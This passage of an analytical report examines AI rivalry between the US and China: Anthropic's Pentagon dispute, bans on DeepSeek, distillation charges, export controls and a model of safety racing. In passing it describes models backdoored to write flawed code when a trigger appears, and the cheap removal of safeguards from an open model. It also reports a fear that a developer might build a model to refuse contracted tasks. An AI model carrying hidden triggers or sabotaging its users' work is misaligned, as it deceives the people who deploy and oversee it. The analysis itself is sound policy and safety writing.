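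There is better evidence on the costs of compliance. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that Europe's 2018 privacy law led about a third of apps to leave Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of those apps may have deserved to go because they depended on misusing data. The AI Act could have a similar effect on small developers, who spread the cost of paperwork over fewer sales. Compliance is required to sell in Europe, but so far there is little sign that it attracts customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

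### What Anthropic refused

The best-documented test of an ethical limit on sales is Anthropic's dispute with the U.S. Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Two courts have considered the dispute.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for this work permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

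That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given what a mistake might do. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

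The department replied that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Its most worrying example came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. He said Anthropic had proposed in December that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Such a call could delay an officer during an attack. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell something has less power over a customer than the word "veto" suggests, at least when other suppliers exist.

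On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second that it was indispensable. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 and stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks.

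### How the government responded

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27 he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

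Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws.

| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | A defence procurement law on supply chain risk | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on March 26 | Refused to pause the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the department, 2–1, September 25 |
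| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The secretary acted within his authority over national security |

The two courts differed most over whether Anthropic might sabotage its own model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version themselves. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim about a secret back door and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

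The majority in Washington considered the danger at an earlier stage, when the model is designed. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas' view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. No test can rule that out, because nobody can read a model's intentions from its weights. But the same is true of every supplier's model, and a company planning sabotage would have good reason not to announce its objections first.

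The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the broader ban on doing business with Anthropic remains unlawful. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

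### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. The company claimed the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

The published wording restricts less than those limits suggest. It lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Since the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", the clause may not forbid much. OpenAI replies that fully autonomous weapons would have to carry the model on board, while its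 models run only in the cloud. That argument works for a drone that has lost its signal but is weaker for one that stays connected.

Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best". On March 2 OpenAI added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. This was a real improvement, but the clause covers only intentional surveillance, and one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

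OpenAI is better able to notice a breach than Anthropic was, because it runs the models itself, with its own filters, and has staff with security clearance working alongside the department. Anthropic had no direct view of how the department used Claude and no technical means of enforcing its policy, so it would have had to rely on the department, a contractor or a whistleblower to report a breach. If OpenAI caught one, it could end the contract, though it would lose the revenue and leave the department without a supplier.

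The public can't be sure what the contract contains. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) describes a contract file he obtained that called for "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then told him hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI insists that the file was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. OpenAI may well be right, but an outsider who had sued for the final contract still couldn't tell.

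### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The department's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court in California that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", so most of the revenue at risk came from other customers. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

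The court's order in March prevented much of this damage, and the surviving part of the designation is narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and so left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

By September, about 90% of the department's classified work had moved from Claude to rivals, Michael said in an interview for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He added that soldiers liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better", though he was not a neutral judge. Another official told Vincent that he paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed those systems, which lacked AI agents and access to his email, more than the models on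 them.

Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's strongest product. The court in California cited reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using the Mythos model in April, while government lawyers were defending the ban. A company with a weaker model would probably have lost much more money from the same refusal.

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Companies use prospectuses to list possible risks, so the warning doesn't show that a loss occurred. The sale went ahead in November.

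The refusal is a stronger signal than most of the delays that developers announced in 2026. Anthropic knew of the threat before it refused, and OpenAI's agreement suggests that softer wording was available. A company that cared only about its image could have signed something similar and advertised its red lines.

The benefit abroad is less clear. The limit on surveillance protects Americans, and the policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so a German bank gets nothing directly from the limit. The bank may admire a supplier that stood up to its own government, but it may also conclude that the US government is prepared to compel an American supplier, which is a reason to buy from Mistral.

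### Two governments' rules on political content

Trump's 2026 attack on a "woke" company echoed his July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. China's 2023 rules for generative AI also require accuracy and respect for "core socialist values".

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
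| Who must comply | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| What the state asks for | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Core socialist values, accuracy and no discrimination |
| A fault that the rule names | Favouring "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion | Inciting subversion of state power |
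| Who checks | The agency that buys the model | The internet regulator, before and after launch |
| Cost of a breach | The contract, plus the cost of removing the model | Penalties that can include suspension of the service |

The Chinese rules apply much more broadly than the American order. An American developer that rejects the order loses only federal customers and can still sell any lawful model to the public, while a Chinese developer that rejects the rules can't legally offer a public chatbot in China. The American order also lets a developer build in an ideological judgment if users can readily see it, for example in published instructions to the model.

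China's technical standard turns such a rule into a test. A model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of questions and refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions, and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

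The American rule has no comparable pass mark. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relies mostly on documents from the supplier and a way for users to report bad answers. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) tried to measure neutrality by having more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models. Respondents saw a left-leaning slant in most of the models, and saw less of it when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. This is a sensible way to measure what Americans consider neutral, but a panel in China might rate the same answers very differently.

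The American and Chinese governments each treat their own requirement as integrity and the other's as bias. Trump's AI Action Plan directed American testers to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and the testers found some. Colville and colleagues report that Chinese officials and scholars argue AI can break through a Western "information cocoon". Their report received funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency.

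The similarity has limits. Chinese law protects the ruling party from criticism, while American courts can overrule the president, as the court in California did when it found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But a supplier to the US government may still have concluded that the administration decides what counts as ideology.

Foreign products built on Chinese models can retain the effects of political training. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign companies that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese framing. Versions that developers had altered to remove censorship kept some of it. Most customers would call this a defect, but some governments may not. Their report describes cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local developers adapted Chinese models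 to censor human rights content or promote a restricted definition of those rights.

### China's offer to developing countries

China presents its AI abroad as inclusive and people-centred, and as something that richer countries are withholding. Part of the appeal is practical and has little to do with China's values. Singapore's digital minister has pointed out that Western models trained mostly on English may not suit Southeast Asia. An open-weight model lets a country add its own languages.

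The offer can include political terms. At a China–Africa summit in September 2024, the two sides agreed on a plan to build AI capacity in Africa. According to Colville and colleagues, the African Union in return accepted the vision of AI security in China's Global AI Governance Initiative. African governments can check whether the training and equipment arrive, and China can check whether African diplomats support its position at the United Nations. Neither side would pay a fine for breaking its word, but China would risk losing votes it has spent years cultivating.

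A more concrete programme is MAZU, an early-warning system for extreme weather that the China Meteorological Administration launched in Shanghai in July 2025. The agency presented a version for cities to Djibouti and Mongolia, and reported trials in more than 30 countries. A year later, Xi promised a weather-warning system to 30 countries. He probably meant MAZU, so some of those countries may already have had it.

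The trials show that China delivered working software, but they do not show that its warnings were better than those the countries already had. A national weather service can test this by comparing each forecast with the weather that followed, which makes MAZU easier to judge than almost any other promise about ethical AI. Replacing the service would be harder, and a country that relies on Chinese data and computing and stops maintaining its own system would have little protection if China withdrew. China would owe it no compensation unless their agreement provided for it.

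## Safety as a reason to restrict foreign AI

A government that doesn't trust a foreign supplier's promises can keep the supplier out. Officials usually allege a risk, publish some evidence for it, choose a law that lets them act, and then bar certain users or suppliers. Their choice of law affects who has to stop using the product and whether the supplier can do anything to get back in.

### The restrictions on DeepSeek

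DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Eight days later, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what it did with users' data. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and was not subject to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. It had also removed its app from Italian app stores, but its website still worked in Italy, which was enough to bring the company under the law. Two days after its first letter, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

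Most of the evidence came from DeepSeek's privacy policy, which was available only in English, didn't give a legal basis for each use of data, and said the data was stored in China. Nobody had to test the model, which helps explain the speed.

The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) also relied on the GDPR, which restricts sending personal data to countries outside the EU. In May the commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop the transfers or make them lawful. DeepSeek did none of these, so the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warned that this could leave two app stores to decide complicated privacy disputes, and that an app might become illegal in one EU country while remaining legal in another.

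A company can, in principle, resolve a data protection complaint. South Korea's privacy commission suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025, and the app returned in late April after the company revised its privacy terms.

Australia acted for different reasons. On February 4, 2025, Stephanie Foster, the head of the Home Affairs department, ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, she was concerned about how much data DeepSeek collected and a foreign government's power over it. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* shows that she used the same power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky later that month. These directions apply only to government bodies, so private companies can still decide whether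 to use the products.

The Czech cabinet banned DeepSeek in state administration in July, according to IntelliNews' *Czech government bans DeepSeek in public administration*. The country's cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, rated the threat "High". The Record reported that NÚKIB cited four Chinese laws that could force the company to share data. Better privacy terms would not resolve that objection, because DeepSeek can't change Chinese law.

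None of these restrictions depended on the model's output. The clearest example of a rule that does is China's requirement that AI services uphold "core socialist values". Under that rule, OpenAI could not lawfully offer ChatGPT in its ordinary form in China, even if it chose to.

| Where | Ground | Who has to act | How the supplier could get back in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Data protection | DeepSeek | Comply with the GDPR |
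| Berlin | Data protection | DeepSeek, then Apple and Google | Stop the transfers or make them lawful |
| South Korea | Data protection | DeepSeek | Revise its terms, as it did |
| Australia | Government security | Federal bodies | Hard, since the concern includes a foreign state's powers |
| Czechia | Government security | State bodies and others under the cybersecurity law | Hard, for the same reason |
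| China, for foreign chatbots | Model behaviour | Anyone serving the public | Change the model's answers |

### What running a model locally fixes

NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* exempts open models that run locally and can't communicate with DeepSeek's servers, so Czech officials may still use them. In Australia, the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* has a similar exemption for models on government systems, provided that the agency takes suitable precautions. Both exemptions make sense if the worry is where the data goes.

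*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, accepts that hosting a Chinese model locally keeps data out of China but points out that the local copy keeps its political training. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for example, found that DeepSeek's R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

The training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write software and found severe flaws in 19% of its answers to ordinary requests. When the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to treat some topics as bad might have had a side effect on its code. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaws. A bank that never mentions Tibet would probably not see the increase, but it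 would still have to check R1's code for severe flaws.

| Risk | Does running the model locally remove it? |
|---|---|
| The developer receives users' data | Yes, if the machine can't contact the developer |
| The developer withdraws the model | Yes for the copy already downloaded, no for later versions |
| Political slant | No |
| Weak refusals | No, though the user can add filters |
| Agent hijacking | No, and a hijacked agent could still send data to an attacker |
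| Faulty code | No |

The risks in the third and later rows of the table also apply to American open-weight models, though in a different form. A ban on one country's models would address these risks only if those models were worse than others, so the argument depends heavily on the results of government tests.

### The House chairmen's case

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees argued for restrictions that would cover local copies as well. Their joint report begins with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Another House committee warned about them in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their products because they were cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks AI could be worse because renamed models are harder to trace than equipment.

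The committees chose three companies as examples and did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot AI. Its customers learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

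The evidence on dependence is less alarming than the comparison with Huawei suggests. DoorDash said that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model also doesn't require work on cell towers, as replacing Huawei equipment does. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, and the committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

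The case for restriction based on misuse is stronger. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the report's figures for stripping the safeguards from Z.AI's newest open model. The refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. But barring Airbnb from using Qwen would not stop a criminal from stripping the safeguards from a different model on their own computer.

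The chairmen also found Chinese military contracts that required the same model families. One tender, for a cyber training facility, required DeepSeek. Another project required models from four developers on a network with no internet connection. These contracts show that the military finds the models useful, but a military can download open weights without the developer's help. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's Llama.

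The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for government use. A hotel chain that does no federal work could keep its Chinese chatbot. The chairmen also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and an American programme to build better open-weight models. The last proposal is a concession that American models trail in this area. Bot Mutiny notes that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

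A classified annex accompanies the report, so the public can't weigh all the evidence. Global Times had already attacked the inquiry in August in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), where Chinese industry experts called it politically driven and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. They may be right about the costs, since the chairmen's own finding that Chinese models are cheaper implies that a forced switch would be expensive for heavy users.

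### What the Commerce Department could ban

Orders to federal agencies don't bind companies such as Airbnb. The Commerce Department added Z.AI to the Entity List in January 2025, but the list restricts exports to a company, not use of its products. This makes it harder for Z.AI to buy chips but doesn't stop American companies or individuals from downloading its model.

The department has another power that could affect private users. A 2019 executive order allows its information and communications technology programme to block dealings in technology from foreign adversaries when it finds an unacceptable security risk. Just Security describes two ways the department has used this power.

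In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's products because Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence, and antivirus software has deep access to a customer's computer. How well the software caught viruses did not affect the decision. An equivalent ban on Moonshot would depend on who could give the company orders, so a perfect score on a safety test would not prevent it.

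The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 covers a whole technology instead of one company. It bars certain software and hardware that connect cars to networks or help them drive themselves, if the supplier is under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar rule for AI could cover every Chinese developer but restrict only high-risk uses, such as running a power grid.

Neither precedent fits open-weight models very well. Kaspersky's software depends on constant updates, so the department could make existing copies less useful by stopping the updates. Cars have to pass through ports and dealers. A model that someone has already downloaded needs neither updates nor a dealer, so the department would have to target the companies that host it, such as cloud services. Just Security proposes this, along with blocking connections to developers' services in China.

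A court could also block a ban. The executive order relies on a law that doesn't let the president restrict the import of "informational materials". In 2020 a federal judge cited that exception when he blocked part of Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. Lawyers challenging a ban would probably argue that freely published weights are informational materials too, and it is hard to predict whether they would win.

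### Testing before restricting

The Just Security essay opposes an immediate ban, which it says would look arbitrary without published evidence. It argues that the government should first test Chinese models and publish the results. According to the essay, American testers examined R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held back the results for months. The essay estimates that a proper testing operation would cost $60 million a year.

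NIST would then write standards covering resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, hidden triggers, and alignment with a foreign adversary's ideology. These would begin as voluntary guidance, but large buyers and government contracts could later require them. NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information became a contract requirement for defence contractors in this way. The Commerce Department would only then decide which models to restrict and for which uses.

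Cloud companies would be affected early. Microsoft once announced that it had tested R1 before hosting it. It now tells customers in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Customers therefore can't assume that a familiar American cloud has checked the models it hosts.

The order of these steps is sensible, but the outcome may be less open than it seems. The author already expects that no Chinese model would come close to passing. An American model, whatever its own slant, could fail a rule against a foreign adversary's ideology only by accident. And if the government eventually followed the Kaspersky precedent, even a Chinese developer that had spent two years meeting the standards would be excluded. The tests can encourage safer models only if developers gain something by passing them.

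Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the worries about Kimi K3 and argued that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". The case for openness is serious. Anyone can test an open model for as long as they like, adapt it to a local language, and keep using it even after a dispute with the developer. Hugging Face's staff needed an open model when American models refused to help investigate an attack. Huang also has a commercial interest in open models, because people who run their own models need chips.

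The Just Security essay replies that people will use good models anyway, so the government should find out what is in them first. Having the weights doesn't make this easy. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have passed these models. Closed American models present the same problem, and outsiders have less access to them.

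### The dispute over distillation

Distillation can be legitimate, as when a developer uses its own large model to train a small one. American companies object when competitors distill their models, which their terms of use forbid. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

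The government took up the complaint in April. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*, the House opened its inquiry a week after the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said that distillation was the core of the developers' work, and that the developers used resellers and shared subscriptions to hide it, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also accused MiniMax of trying to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

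The advisory is detailed, but some of the details are questionable. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September. DeepSeek had released the original V3 and R1 by January 2025. Later versions of both could explain part of this, but not how DeepSeek could have distilled models before their release. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits commercial use. These problems don't refute the main charge, but they matter because outsiders can't see the account records and have to trust the agencies' summary.

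The claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development is also hard to judge from the numbers. The agencies counted billions of tokens (pieces of words) across all six companies. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so a few billion would be a tiny part of its training data. But a small number of good examples can be very valuable late in training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models to reason.

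DeepSeek has answered part of the accusation. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that V3 was trained on web text containing many AI-written answers, so the model could have picked up some of OpenAI's work indirectly. This may well explain why a model occasionally calls itself ChatGPT, but it wouldn't explain thousands of fake accounts. It also doesn't address the case of Moonshot, which the agencies accuse of using large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

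Anthropic also presents distillation as a safety problem, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Training on Claude's answers doesn't copy the filters around Claude. It may not copy Claude's refusals either, since a developer that wants Claude's programming skill will ask it about programming, not nerve agents. But a developer can train its own model to refuse, wherever the skill came from, and a model that copied Claude's refusals might even be safer as a result. Weak safeguards in a Chinese model could just as well come from its developer spending little on them. To show that distillation is to blame, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one on Claude's answers and one on other data, and compare their refusals.

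One of the agencies' remedies could make American models less reliable. They advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is worth less. Suppose 100 accounts in 100,000 belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 distillers and 999 ordinary customers. About 92% of the accounts that received altered answers would therefore belong to ordinary customers, who wouldn't know their answers had been changed. A company that followed this advice would need a much better detector or have to accept some damage to its claims of reliability.

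### China's warnings and controls

China usually responds to restrictions by saying that other governments define national security too broadly, a complaint Xi repeated in Shanghai. After several countries restricted DeepSeek in February 2025, the foreign ministry also said that China would never require companies to collect or store data illegally. That statement doesn't address the Czech objection, which was about what Chinese law allows.

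China makes similar arguments about foreign products. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, citing a security review whose details it did not publish. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The regulator gave no technical evidence of a backdoor, but it could point to a proposal by American lawmakers to make exported chips report their location. The regulator's warning also helped Chinese chipmakers.

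On October 16, 2026, China proposed draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry said the AI controls were meant to keep the technology "safe and controllable", according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The ministry gave the example of AI that writes and mutates malicious code to attack infrastructure. It also said the draft was routine and did not target any particular country.

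China would ban the export of some technologies and require a licence for others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists as banned the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the rules would cover putting a restricted model on servers abroad, but not access through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

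The exemption for online access fits the stated aim fairly well, because the developer keeps control of the model. Exempting weights that are already public is simply realistic. The easier licensing for open-source exports fits less well, because a downloadable model would be the most useful kind to an attacker. That licensing makes more sense if Beijing also wants Chinese models to keep spreading. The ban on exporting models trained on sensitive data protects China's secrets more than it protects people abroad from misuse.

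Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, although the consultation ran until November 15. According to an account linked to Chinese state television, cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open release and overseas licensing by October 22. So the rules had not stopped Chinese models from going abroad, but they did give Beijing a way to restrict them. Airbnb could keep its current Qwen model, but it can't be sure of getting the next one. This supports the House chairmen's warning about dependence better than most of their own evidence does.

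A developer can tighten its licence terms without government action. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that offer models as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their annual revenue passes $20 million.

### Do warnings change what buyers do?

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model platform over the year before the House report. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) put the Chinese share at about 17% for the year to August 2025. The two counts may not use the same method, but they suggest adoption grew quickly while governments were issuing warnings.

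Downloads are a rough measure of adoption, because one company's automated system can download a model a thousand times, while a single download can serve a million customers. The figures are also worldwide, so they include many people whose governments never warned them. Adoption might have grown even faster without the warnings. The companies in the House report are better evidence in one respect, because they had lawyers and security staff and could easily have learned of the warnings, yet they used Chinese models.

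The price difference helps to explain why. Suppose a company can pay $1.7 million a year for an American model or a seventeenth of that, $100,000, for a Chinese one that does the job equally well. It saves $1.6 million. If a serious security failure would cost it $20 million, the American model is the better buy only if the Chinese one raises the chance of such a failure by more than 8 percentage points a year:

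$1.6 million / $20 million = 8%

Few public warnings give a company reason to believe a number that large, especially for a model on its own servers. For a light user that would save only $16,000, the threshold drops to 0.08 points, so far less persuasion is needed. Warnings should therefore be least effective with the heaviest users, who worry the House chairmen most. The company also doesn't count harm to others, such as customers whose data an attacker steals.

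*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who expects companies to ignore security for a lower price "as always". That is a little unfair to Airbnb, which dealt with the data risk by keeping its models on American servers. Companies seem to respond to warnings about problems they can fix cheaply. They have less reason to act on warnings about Beijing's influence, which doesn't raise their costs or cause technical errors.

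Orders work better than warnings where the government is the customer, because an Australian civil servant told to delete an app gives up no savings by complying. Cursor's users couldn't weigh warnings about Chinese models against any savings, because they didn't know they were using one. Telling them which models the product uses would do more than another warning, and it would cost Anysphere, Cursor's developer, very little.

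## How rivalry changes the effort put into safety

Rivalry might lead a developer to do less safety work, because the work takes time, or more, because customers and governments may reward it. Researchers have modelled both possibilities, and the events of 2025 and 2026 are a rough test of them.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of how rivalry affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

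The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ, and it chooses safety level *s*. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success and its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays when:

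*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth just under 0.4 to the second team, more than the 0.3 it would expect from letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5).

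| Lead | Safety level at enmity 1 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leading team that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. On this reasoning, a government could add to the danger by publishing how many months ahead its developers are.

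Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster too. With five teams instead of two, the two chances rise to 80% and 83%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

Nobody can measure a lead of 0.2 or an enmity of 0.5 in the real world, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with a finish line. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that assumption, pointing out that AI development is continuous and that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

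### The race to the top

Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of the opposite view, that competition can make developers safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that Anthropic wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". He expects competitors to copy a responsible practice once it helps a company attract staff, customers or favourable coverage.

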